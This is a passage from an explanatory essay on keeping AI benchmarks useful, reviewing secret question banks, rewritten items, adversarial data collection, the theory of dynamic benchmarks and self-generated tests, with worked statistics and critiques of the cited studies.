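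A secret bank may also contain questions that models have already seen, since university exams can circulate online for years. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by hiding part of each question and asking models to fill it in. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 224 of 1,000 questions from C-Eval, a public Chinese benchmark, and 179 of 1,000 from the secret bank. DeepSeek-V3 completed 136 and 80. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the public benchmarks have leaked badly and that their bank has not. I find the evidence more mixed, because o3-mini completed more questions from the secret bank (75) than from C-Eval (45), and some blanks are probably easy to guess.

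When each model gets different questions, the scores may not be comparable. Zhang and colleagues consider absolute scores unreliable here, so they also report each score as a percentage of the top model's, which turns GPT-5's 87.90 into 93.84. But this divides every score in their main results by the same number, 93.67, so it can't change the order of the models or correct for a model getting easier questions. The ranking depends instead on large, balanced draws of questions. With a draw of 1,000, a score near 90% has a standard error of just under 1 point, and the order of the models stayed the same when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with draws of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000.

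New draws from the same bank don't get harder as models improve, so this design doesn't prevent saturation. Eleven of the 17 models in the main results scored between 87 and 94. The bank also keeps its original mix of subjects, and its answers can go out of date. Zhang and colleagues report that they have released the full bank so that others can reproduce their work, but this means later models could be trained on it.

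### Old items rewritten

Rewriting an existing benchmark takes less work than writing a new one. Wang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Self-Evolving*, took 100 items from each of four benchmarks and used GPT-4 in several roles to rewrite them. GPT-4 first answered the original items, and the system kept the 365 it got right. GPT-4 then rewrote each of these, checked the new answer, wrote a wrong answer, and checked that the wrong answer was wrong. The system discarded any item that failed a check.

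One original item is about a woman called Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the question is how much she makes a day. The answer is $18. GPT-4 could rewrite such an item in six ways:

- rephrase the story
- add irrelevant details, such as milk from Janet's cows
- change the facts, so that the ducks lay 20 eggs and the answer becomes $27.50
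- ask a different question about the same story
- ask a harder question, such as how many days Janet needs to save $100
- ask about a part of the reasoning, such as which steps the solution needs

On GSM8K, which this item comes from, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 93.3% on the original questions to 60.8% on the different and harder ones. The whole drop can't be attributed to memorization, because questions with more steps are harder. Rephrasing a question or adding irrelevant details doesn't change the required calculation, so these changes are better checks for memorized wording. They had only a limited effect across the four benchmarks.

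Rewriting test items seems to weaken the effect of a leak. Wang and colleagues deliberately trained a small Llama 2 model on the original items, which raised its score on them. Its advantage over the version without this training was smaller on the rewritten items. The rewritten items were also fairly good. The researchers checked 115 that ChatGPT had failed and accepted 110.

The harder questions can also help with saturation. GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT on GSM8K grew from less than 10 points to about 20. But this comparison is hard to interpret because GPT-4 wrote the new questions, and it scored 100% on the originals only because the system had removed every question GPT-4 got wrong. *Towards Self-Evolving Benchmarks* (2025) argues that such rewrites mainly test robustness and do little to make the tasks more complex.

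Rewriting leaves the mix of tasks largely unchanged, since a benchmark of school word problems still consists of such problems after the names and numbers change. It can also introduce false answers. Wang and colleagues warn that changing key details in BoolQ, a reading test that uses real facts, can produce passages that contradict the real world.

### Answers recomputed from live data

None of these designs directly deals with answers that change after someone has written them down. Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent for last week's audience sizes. The correct answer changes every week, even if the question stays the same for years.

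*Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks* (Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing the answer to each test question as a small program that calculates it. At test time, the agent answers the question while the program runs on the same data. A judge model then breaks both results into single claims and matches them. If the agent makes 14 claims, the program's result contains 12 and 5 match, precision is 5/14, or 36%, and recall is 5/12, or 42%. Low precision suggests invented or wrong claims, and low recall suggests missing ones.

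The team, from Adobe, compared the judge's pass or fail verdicts with those of human experts on 53 cases. They report that the correlation was 0.427 when the judge was given code, 0.331 when it was given written instructions for finding the answer, and −0.379 when it was given no reference. They describe the gain from code over written instructions as 29%, but the published precision and recall imply that the judge agreed with the experts on 34 of the 53 cases with code, 33 with written instructions and 17 with no reference. So the study is good evidence that having some reference answer helps, but very little evidence that code is better than written instructions.

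The study also didn't test the method's main advantage. The database was synthetic, and in the worked example the code looks up a stored specification instead of calculating an answer from live data. The idea is still sound for questions that a program can answer, because the answer key updates along with the data. But the questions don't update, so the test can stop matching what analysts ask. The code can also become wrong if, for example, the company changes its definition of an active customer. Experts have to write and review each program, which Tamhane and colleagues say takes more work than writing a reference answer.

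### The case for generating tests at evaluation time

In the position paper *Static Benchmarks Are Broken*, Rossiello and Subramaniam (2026) go further and argue for replacing static tests with synthetic ones that a system generates afresh at each evaluation, so that no model can have trained on the items. They consider the remaining problems of generated tests solvable, unlike the structural problems of static tests.

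*The Illusion of Mastery* makes a similar case and adds details about how this could work. If a game level has five features that can each take ten values, a generator can produce 100,000 versions of it, too many to memorize one by one. Software can check that each version has a solution. The essay accepts that some faulty items will get through, but argues that evaluators can correct for them. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the items is faulty and a system passes faulty items at a rate $q$, its observed pass rate is

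$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon q$$

where $p$ is its pass rate on sound items. With 5% faulty items, a 10% pass rate on those and an observed score of 80%, the corrected score is about 83.7%. Someone still has to check a sample of items to estimate $\varepsilon$, and $q$ can differ between systems.

The argument about contamination is strong for individual items but weaker for the generator, because a developer who has or can imitate the generator can train on a million similar items. ICLR Blogposts also acknowledge that superficial variation isn't enough. In one case, models did equally well on a problem about a card game and the same problem retold about an operating system. Experts still have to decide which features to vary.

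Fixed public tests have a structural problem because leaked items can't be made secret again, but refreshed tests seem to have one too. If a new version replaces everything, its scores don't directly show whether this year's systems are better than last year's. The usual remedy is to keep something the same between versions, which makes part of the test static again.

Regularly refreshed tests also make results harder to repeat. Other researchers can check a result on generated items only if the evaluator saves the items, or saves the generator and its random settings. Once these are public, developers can train on the items. ArxivRoll handles this reasonably well by publishing each round after use. Anyone can then check the old result, but nobody should use that round to test a newer model.

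### Uneven difficulty and small rounds

If a new round happens to be 5 points harder, an unchanged system will seem 5 points worse. This is a particular risk with items from competitions or news, because nobody controls their difficulty, and adding more items of the same kind doesn't help. Test makers shift the difficulty on purpose when they choose items because a current model failed them.

Generating test items by mechanical rules can keep their difficulty fairly steady. On ArxivRoll's sentence-ordering items in computer science, Llama 3.3 70B scored 37.3% in the 2024b round and 36.9% in 2025a. Another large open model, Nemotron 70B, went from 33.3% to 33.0%. All four standard errors were below 1 point, so the two rounds seem about equally hard.

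On the same kind of items, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 57.1% to 48.0%. The likely reason is that it answered far fewer of them. To save money, Liang and colleagues use a compact version with about 50 items for each field and item type. For a pass rate near one half, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.071$$

or about 7 points. The difference between two independent rounds has the errors of both, which gives $\sqrt{7.1^2 + 7.1^2}$, or about 10 points. Claude Sonnet 4's fall of 9 points is therefore smaller than one standard error and tells us almost nothing about the model.

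The table shows how the error shrinks with larger rounds, again for a pass rate of one half. The last column shows how much a system's pass rate must change between rounds for the usual 95% interval to exclude zero.

| Items per round | Standard error of one score | Standard error of a change | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 10.0 points | 19.6 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 5.0 points | 9.8 points |
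| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 2.2 points | 4.4 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 1.0 points | 2.0 points |

Test makers therefore have to trade freshness against precision. A team that can produce 1,200 new items a year could release them all at once, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, or release 100 a month, with a standard error of 5. The monthly test would give leaks less time to spread, but it would miss most real improvements from one month to the next. Pooling items from several fields makes the overall scores more precise. The compact 2025a round has 1,107 items, and its overall scores have standard errors of about 1.5 points. Even so, the top four models scored from 42.7% to 44.3%, too close to rank with confidence.

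### Why old scores expire

Refreshed tests work best for comparing systems that take the same round. Suppose a system's score in a round is the sum of its general level $a$, an effect $b$ for how easy that round is, and chance error. If systems A and B both take round 1, the expected difference between their scores is

$$(a_A + b_1) - (a_B + b_1) = a_A - a_B$$

and the ease of the round cancels out. If B takes round 2 instead, the difference also contains $b_1 - b_2$, and the scores alone can't show how large that is. The cancellation assumes that a hard round is equally hard for both systems, which won't be exactly true if, say, it has more chemistry and one system is weak at chemistry.

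Testing models on the same round also makes the comparison more precise, because they answer the same items. ArxivRoll loses some of this benefit in its overall table, where the commercial models answered about 1,100 items but many open models appear to have answered tens of thousands, judging by their standard errors of only 0.1 or 0.2 points.

Suppose system A scored 62% in January and B, a newer system, scores 66% in July. B's 4-point lead could come entirely from an easier round. The fair solution is to run A on the July items, but that costs money, and A's developer may have withdrawn it by then. Running B on the January items wouldn't settle the question, because those items are now public and B may have trained on them. Unless the two rounds are linked, for example by secret items that appear in both, A's January score can only be compared with the scores of other systems tested in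 that round.

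## Does collecting the cases a model fails keep a benchmark useful?

Adversarial collection is meant to delay saturation by building each round of a test from the current model's mistakes. Developers also add these mistakes to the training data for the next model. People usually write the hard cases, though AI models can too. The new items can't be too easy for the model they were written to fool, but they also depend on that model's particular weaknesses.

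### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams et al., 2019) applied this method to natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each writer received a passage and one of these three labels, and had to write a statement that fitted the label but that the model would misjudge. In one passage, a goose ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. It follows that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, but the model labelled that statement "neither".

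Writers saw the model's answer immediately and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked the apparent failures, and only confirmed ones could enter the test set. The table shows the results for three rounds as shares of all the statements people wrote.

| Round | Model to fool | Apparent failures | Confirmed failures | Apparent failures not confirmed |
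|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 38% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 51% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with more training data | 17.5% | 8.6% | 51% |

The models became harder to fool. The average time needed to get one confirmed failure rose from 199 seconds in round 1 to 355 in round 2.

But the models also ranked differently on this test. RoBERTa does better than BERT on ordinary NLI tests. On the round 2 test, which consists of items RoBERTa got wrong, RoBERTa scored 19.3% after training on the round 1 data, while BERT scored 32.6% after similar training. Guessing would score 33%, so BERT did no better than chance, and it scored higher than RoBERTa because people had chosen the items to make RoBERTa fail.

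*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public web platform, starting with NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. By the following year, the platform had 24 tasks and about 559,000 collected examples, according to *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022).

The Dynabench paper addresses several objections to this method. People writing test items may concentrate on the latest model's weaknesses while newer models lose abilities that older ones had, so Kiela and colleagues recommend also testing on every earlier round and on good static tests. They suggest collecting items against several different models, so that the items don't depend too heavily on one. They accept that scores from different rounds aren't comparable, but they planned to have developers upload their models to the platform so that old models could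 be tested on new items. This would solve much of the comparison problem with refreshed tests.

### Does it make models more robust?

Cases that make good training data don't necessarily make a good test, and most of the follow-up research has been about training. Nie and colleagues found that adding their data to RoBERTa's training set raised its score on a test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. Many of the round 1 items had involved numbers. The score on MNLI, an older general test, rose only from 90.6% to 91.0%.

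The best evidence against a general benefit is a randomized experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021). The researchers assigned 741 people to write questions about short passages, either while trying to fool one of two models or with no model present. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests. But BERT trained on questions written to fool BERT did significantly worse on 9 of 12 outside datasets than BERT trained on ordinary questions, and on 6 of these the difference was more than 10 points.

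Trying to fool the model also changed what people asked. In two sets of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at dates, so writers who earned a bonus for fooling it moved on to other subjects.

One round of collecting a model's failures may not be enough. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds of NLI collection on ten passages. One group of writers tried to fool a model that was retrained after every round, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote without a model. For the first four rounds, training on the third group's data gave the best results on an expert-written test about the same passages. By round 20, the model trained on the first group's data made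 26% fewer errors than the one trained on the third group's.

This advantage didn't extend to two outside NLI tests, where the models from all three groups were about as accurate as the model they started from. Many rounds can help a model cover a narrow, fixed set of passages thoroughly, but the study gives no evidence that they prepare it for a different distribution.

### Does it make a fair test?

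In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took existing tests and removed the items that simple classifiers could solve using one model's internal representations. They did this with each of 18 models and scored all 18 on the items that remained.

Filtering with stronger models generally made the tests harder for all models. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the models' ranking changed with the choice of filter, and a model typically fell several places when the researchers used it as the filter. Some of this instability is expected when all the scores fall between 35% and 45%, since a few items can then change a model's rank, but the drop for the model used as the filter is harder to explain this way.

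Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that adversarial test sets guarantee low scores for current models but obscure the abilities that people want to measure. Low scores leave room for improvement, but whether that improvement matters depends on how often the collected cases occur in the target distribution, which the collection process doesn't measure.

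### A theory of the rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, ask whether the process keeps producing better models if it runs for long enough. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of all inputs that matter, $\mathcal{D}_0$ the starting data and $f(x)$ the correct answer to input $x$. In round $t$, developers use a training method $\mathcal{A}$ to fit a model $h_t$ to the current data $\mathcal{D}_t$. People then collect the inputs in $\mathcal{D}$ that this model gets wrong, and mix them with the starting data and all earlier failures:

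$$h_t = \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_t), \qquad \overline{\mathcal{D}}_t = \mathcal{D}\,|_{\,h_t(x) \neq f(x)}, \qquad \mathcal{D}_{t+1} = \mathrm{mix}(\mathcal{D}_0, \overline{\mathcal{D}}_0, \dots, \overline{\mathcal{D}}_t)$$

The main results assume that a perfect model exists, and that training finds a model with an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ on the current round's data. The aim is an error rate well below $\epsilon$ on $\mathcal{D}$, because the few cases that a 95% accurate model misses may be the ones that matter in practice.

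Three rounds are enough to do this if the three models vote. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the starting data match $\mathcal{D}$, and the parts of each mixture have equal weight. The first model errs on at most $\epsilon$ of the inputs. Its failures make up half of the second round's data, so the second model can get at most $2\epsilon$ of them wrong without exceeding its total allowance of $\epsilon$. The first two models therefore make the same mistake on at most $2\epsilon \times \epsilon = 2\epsilon^2$ of all inputs. The same reasoning gives $3\epsilon^2$ for the first and third models and $6\epsilon^2$ for the second and third. A majority vote fails only when at least two models are wrong, so

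$$\text{error of the vote} \le 2\epsilon^2 + 3\epsilon^2 + 6\epsilon^2 = 11\epsilon^2$$

The error is of order $\epsilon^2$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and ignoring the constant, it falls from 10% to 1%.

More rounds may not reduce the error further, because all the models can keep missing the same small set of inputs. Suppose again that $\epsilon = 0.1$. Each model errs on 2.5% of inputs, including 0.125% that every model gets wrong. These shared inputs make up only 5% of each collection of failures, so a new model can get all of them wrong and stay within the 10% error limit. After 20 such models, each one's failures have less than 5% of the weight in the mixture, so a new model can repeat all of an earlier model's mistakes. Shirali and colleagues describe this as a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned in earlier rounds.

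Voting can't correct the mistakes that the models share. The proof constructs cases in which the error stays at $\epsilon^2/8$ or more, whatever the number of rounds and the weights in the mixture. These are worst cases, and some sequences of models can do better. Extra rounds might also improve the constant, since the gap between $\epsilon^2/8$ and $11\epsilon^2$ is large. But the proof rules out a guarantee that more rounds will reduce the error to a smaller order than $\epsilon^2$.

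A two-level design has a better guarantee. It runs the three-round process and treats the majority vote of the three models as a single combined model. People collect the cases this combined model fails, developers add them to the starting data, and a second three-round process begins. A third follows in the same way. The final answer is the majority vote of the three combined models, which use nine models in all.

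The resulting error is of order $\epsilon^3$, rather than the $\epsilon^4$ that squaring the error twice would give. The first vote is wrong on about $\epsilon^2$ of inputs. The second vote can still get a share of order $\epsilon$ of those inputs wrong, because they are so rare in $\mathcal{D}$ that they hardly appear among the new failures its own rounds collect. Both votes can therefore be wrong on about $\epsilon^2 \times \epsilon = \epsilon^3$ of inputs. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, that is 0.1%.

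The constants matter a great deal in practice, as the upper bounds from the proofs show:

| Design | Ignoring constants, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Proven bound, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Proven bound, $\epsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Vote of three rounds, $11\epsilon^2$ | 1% | 11% | 0.11% |
| Two-level vote, $543\epsilon^3$ | 0.1% | 54.3% | 0.054% |

At an error rate of 10%, neither design has a proven advantage over a single model. At 1%, three rounds reduce the error bound ninefold. The two-level design halves that reduced bound but needs three times as many rounds. The actual errors may be much lower than these bounds.

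Shirali and colleagues also simulated the simple process 100 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and 50 times on SNLI, an older NLI dataset. They kept only the items that a base model had classified correctly, so that zero error was possible. They replaced the human collectors with a program that gave more weight to each new model's mistakes. The majority vote did not reach zero error on either dataset. On CIFAR-10, runs that did badly at the start tended to keep doing badly.

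The simulations also suggest that the worst case in the proof resembles something that happens in practice. In the proof, the mistakes shared by the first few models are also the vote's mistakes, and the researchers measured how closely this held on the images. The measure at round 4 had a correlation of 0.46 with the vote's error at round 25, while the vote's own error at round 4 was a poor predictor. The networks were very small, with 40,000 parameters for images and 120,000 for text, so the level at which they stopped improving is weak evidence about today's models.

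### Wrong labels pile up

If the answer key contains mistakes, adversarial collection finds those too. Suppose a model truly errs on 3% of items, and on another 2% it is right but the key is wrong. Someone who collects its apparent failures gets 5% of the items, and 40% of those are bad. If training then reduces the true errors to 1%, two thirds of the collected failures are bad. For a share $e$ of true errors and $m$ of items mislabelled against the model, the bad share is

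$$\frac{m}{m+e}$$

and it approaches 100% as the model becomes perfect.

Shirali and colleagues prove a related result for items with random labels, which no model can predict. Suppose 5% of items have random labels, with two labels possible, and training comes within 1 percentage point of the best achievable error. Their formula implies that these items make up at least 38% of the data in the next round. They remain a substantial part of the data for more rounds as the ratio of random labels to $\epsilon$ grows. Models trained on this data may then get worse at the ordinary items.

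Real datasets show signs that collecting a model's failures also collects ambiguous or mislabelled items. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with stronger models left items on which human annotators agreed less. In Adversarial NLI, the share of apparent failures that checkers did not confirm rose from 38% to 51% as the model improved. Some of the unconfirmed items may have been labelled correctly, and writers may have turned to more doubtful statements when good ones stopped fooling the model.

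Checking the items helps considerably. When an expert examined 500 confirmed items from each round of Adversarial NLI, only 3% to 4% were ambiguous or had a debatable label. But as models improve, the same checking leaves a larger share of bad items. If checkers catch 90% of the bad items in the example above and keep every good one, 17% of the remaining items are bad when the model's true error rate is 1%, and half are bad when it is 0.2%.

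### When the target moves

The theory is about the model that the process produces, so proving that the vote has a low error doesn't show that the collected items rank other systems fairly. The theory also assumes unlimited data and people who can find a model's failures and sample them evenly. Shirali and colleagues note that these generous assumptions strengthen their negative results but make it less clear how far the positive ones apply in practice.

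The theory allows the starting data to differ from the target distribution. The distance $d$ between them is the most that the rate at which two candidate models disagree can differ from one to the other. The bound for three rounds becomes $11\epsilon^2 + 8\epsilon d$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $d = 0.1$, this is 0.91%, compared with 11% for a single model trained on the starting data. Collecting failures from the target distribution can therefore make up for poorly matched starting data, but the proof guarantees this only if the target $\mathcal{D}$ stays the same between rounds.

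If the target does move, old failures can become bad test items, because the process keeps every earlier failure in the mixture, including questions whose correct answers have since changed. An up-to-date model then appears to fail these questions, so anyone filtering the stored items for hard cases will select them. Suppose a model makes true errors on 1% of items. If outdated answers raise the share of mislabelled items from 2% to 4%, those items go from two thirds of the model's apparent failures to 80%. Test makers therefore need to recheck old answers before reusing them, especially for items that the best models fail.

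Changing a benchmark's inputs between rounds also makes the failure rate hard to interpret. In the third round of Adversarial NLI, the confirmed failure rate rose from 8.1% to 8.6%, even though the model had more training data. Nie and colleagues had added news, fiction and other kinds of text for that round. On the Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell to 6.9%. Without that breakdown, the effect of the new text would have looked like a lack of progress.

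A collection of failures can't show how well a system does on current inputs, even if its answer key is correct, because it leaves out most of what the system gets right. Measuring this requires a random sample of current inputs, selected without any model's help and with freshly checked answers. The collected failures can serve as a separate test of known weaknesses, preferably drawn from several models so that none is tested only on its own mistakes.

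## How can an AI system write its own tests?

In projects such as Dynabench, people write the hard questions and a model only has to answer them. An AI system can also do the whole job: decide what to ask, write the question, supply the answer and run the test. If the system takes the test as well, the test is self-generated. Most designs follow some version of this procedure:

1. Choose what to probe, such as a skill, a subject or a suspected weakness.
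2. Propose a task.
3. Supply the correct answer, or a program that can check answers.
4. Test that the task is solvable and that the stored answer is right.
5. Remove tasks that repeat earlier ones.
6. Adjust the difficulty.
7. Give the task to the system under test, usually several times.
8. Record the task and the results, so that later tasks can build on them.

Current models can easily do most of what writing a test requires. Getting correct answers is harder, because the model often can't reliably answer the most useful questions. Deciding what to ask is also hard, since the model may be unable to identify gaps in its own knowledge.

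### Starting from almost nothing

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) gives one model the role of scientist and another model, or the same one, the role of subject.

The scientist model keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!". In each round it is given a random selection from the archive and writes a new family of tasks as a Python program, with instructions, several examples and a scoring rule. The program checks the response when a task has a single correct answer, and GPT-4o grades responses to open-ended tasks. The scientist model also checks its draft for errors and makes the task harder or easier depending on how well the subject model performs.

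To remove duplicates, the system converts each task description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses these lists to find the most similar tasks in the archive. The scientist then decides whether the new task is different enough to be interesting. The subject attempts each task the scientist keeps several times. The system records consistent success in the archive as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

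With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about $0.10 per task. GPT-4o failed some surprisingly simple tasks. One was to reverse the order of the words in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalize each word and replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o did the first two steps but did not replace "dog". But it solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online.

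In a survey, people judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic grades agreed fairly well with human grades, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic grader was slightly too generous and agreed less with people on very difficult tasks.

A task can seem clear to survey participants and still be faulty. In one example that Lu and colleagues highlight as a success, GPT-4o is asked to identify a solid object from three views. The front view shows a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, so the object should be 7 units tall, but the side view gives a total height of 5. GPT-4o described a pyramid without mentioning the conflict, and Lu and colleagues present this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. A grader with no independent solution can easily miss such an error.

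### Building the question backwards

One way to get a reliable answer is to find the solution first and then write a question that fits it. *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called TRACE that uses this method to turn existing tasks into harder ones. A proposer studies the original task and suggests ways to make it harder. An executor then explores these ideas with a web browser and code, recording each action and its result. It writes the new question only after reaching an answer.

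For example, the original question might ask for the name of Taylor Swift's debut album. The executor finds a music video for a song on the album, identifies the male lead, and discovers that he starred in a long-running TV series and also released music. The new question describes him without naming him and asks for the title of his debut album. To answer it, a system has to follow the whole chain.

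TRACE accepts a harder task only if its recorded solution can be reproduced. A validator repeats each step and compares the result with the record, then checks the logic of the whole solution and whether the answer is unique. Reproducing the solution is much better evidence that the task can be solved than a model's claim that it can. But the validator can reproduce a wrong answer if the executor misinterpreted a condition or used an inaccurate web page. The logic check might catch the mistake, but in the experiments the proposer, executor and validator were all Qwen3-Coder-480B, so the validator may make the same mistake as the executor.

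A second model then attempts the task without seeing the solution, and TRACE rejects any task this model solves reliably. This removes easy tasks but, like adversarial collection, can keep tasks whose stored answers are wrong. TRACE could catch more of these errors by also rejecting tasks that independent solvers never get right, though this would remove some of the hardest valid tasks.

Guo and colleagues tried TRACE on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require reasoning, web browsing and other tools. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved.

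| Model | Original GAIA | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 45.5% | 26.0% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 41.8% | 24.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.1% | 15.1% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 25.5% | 19.2% | 17.4% |

The tasks became harder, but the test separated the models less clearly. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 20 points to less than 6. The percentages imply that the second round had only 69 tasks, so the best model solved four more than the worst. Some scores on GAIA's most difficult level even rose, but the second round seems to have had only eight tasks at that level.

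TRACE did better on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. After four rounds, Qwen3-235B's accuracy had fallen from 94.0% to 71.7%, but the three models still ranked in the same order and their scores were almost as far apart as before. So a test can become harder without becoming less informative, but lower scores alone don't show that it has improved.

Guo and colleagues did not have people review all the new tasks, and they acknowledge that hidden biases and flaws may remain.

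### A teacher, a student and a referee

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses models to write problems about flaws in short texts. An easy problem might have four sentences about cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs) and one about photosynthesis. The model being tested has to find the sentence that doesn't belong. A harder version replaces the photosynthesis sentence with one about social conformity, which is also a topic in psychology but still interrupts the passage. There are seven types of problem, including contradictions, ambiguous pronouns and sentences in the wrong order.

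A teacher model writes each problem, an orchestrator checks it and a student tries to solve it. If the student succeeds, the teacher writes a harder version and the orchestrator checks that too. This continues until the student fails or reaches a limit on attempts, and the last valid problem goes into the benchmark. In the main experiments, one model played all three roles. Four models each produced a benchmark of 700 problems this way, and 12 models attempted all four benchmarks.

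The final problems were much harder than the first versions. The published scores imply that accuracy fell by about 28 points on average, although the paper's text gives 37.3.

In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote problems with and without the orchestrator, then reviewed them. It approved 87.1% of those written with the orchestrator and 38.1% of those written without it. The four models tested also scored 4 to 8 points higher on the checked problems, so some of the difficulty of the unchecked problems probably came from bad questions.

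This is good evidence that an automatic check helps, but the check is far from independent. All the quality ratings came from models, and GPT-4o rejected about 13% of the problems that it had approved as orchestrator. The orchestrator also sees the teacher's answer before deciding whether the problem is sound, and it is instructed to be lenient with the harder versions.

The scores also give reason to doubt the study's conclusion that the test stays useful as models improve. On GPT-4o's final benchmark, six models from four developers scored between 71.9% and 72.9%, a range smaller than the standard error of a single score. The test therefore couldn't distinguish GPT-4o from the newer o3-mini and o4-mini, which Yoa and colleagues use as stand-ins for future models. It may not measure what had improved, or many of the remaining errors may come from faulty problems.

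The scores on the sentence-order problems are especially suspicious. The task is to judge whether a paragraph is in a sensible order, so random guessing would be right half the time. Yet 11 of the 12 models scored 30% or less on the problems GPT-4o wrote. One explanation is that the system kept problems that GPT-4o had failed, and other models tend to make the same mistakes. Another is that many of the stored answers are wrong. Having people answer a sample of the problems would help to settle this.

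### Setting tasks near another copy's limit

Developers also train models on tasks that the models write themselves. In proposer-solver training, one copy of a model sets tasks near the limit of what another copy can solve, and both improve through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful outputs. The tasks are meant to be good practice material rather than to measure ability, but the experiments are relevant to testing because they show what happens to the tasks and answers as the difficulty rises.

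In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model alternates between proposing tasks and solving them. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. As solver, it gets two of these three parts and has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program. Because the output comes from running the program, the stored answer is correct however hard the task is.

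The proposer's reward depends on the share $\bar{s}$ of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{s} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{s} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{s} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the solver makes eight attempts at each task, a task earns the highest reward, $1 - 1/8 = 0.875$, when the solver succeeds exactly once. Tasks that it never solves or always solves earn nothing. This training used no human-written tasks and raised the average scores of coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively.

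Many questions can't be answered by running a program. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore let the solver supply the answers. A challenger, which starts as a copy of the same model, writes mathematics questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the stored one. If a share $\hat{p}$ of the answers agree with it, the challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetitive questions, is

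$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. The system keeps the questions from a pool of 8,000 for which three to seven of the ten answers match. It then trains the solver to give the stored answers.

This worked well at first. After three rounds, the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model had risen by 6.5 points. To see how the questions were changing, Huang and colleagues took 200 from each round and compared the stored answers with GPT-4o's, which they treated as correct. They also gave all three sets to the solver from the first round.

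| Questions from | First-round solver's score | Stored answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 59% | 79% |
| Round 2 | 53% | 69% |
| Round 3 | 47% | 63% |

The self-assigned answers became less accurate as the questions became harder. The 16-point fall is too large to attribute to the choice of 200 questions, but the exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4o also makes mistakes.

These errors would be a serious problem in a test. On the third set, a system that answered every question correctly would score 63%, while one that always gave the solver's most common answer, even when that answer was wrong, would score 100%.

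The reward may also encourage bad questions. If a question has two reasonable interpretations, the solver may split its answers evenly between them, which earns the challenger the maximum reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes the related criticism that uncertainty shows only how confused the solver is, not whether solving the problem would teach it to use tools. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement among several versions of the solver. This can find questions on which each version is confident but the versions disagree, though an ambiguous question could produce the same pattern.

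The average score of R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model peaked at 49.1% after the third round and fell to 46.5% after the fourth, still above its starting score of 42.6%. Smaller models peaked earlier. Huang and colleagues consider the falling accuracy of the stored answers a potential bottleneck, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline it caused.

Scores on self-generated tests don't reliably show how a system's ability changes during this kind of training, because the difficulty of the tests changes too. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the solver's accuracy drops sharply whenever the challenger supplies a new batch of harder questions.

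### What the writer never asks

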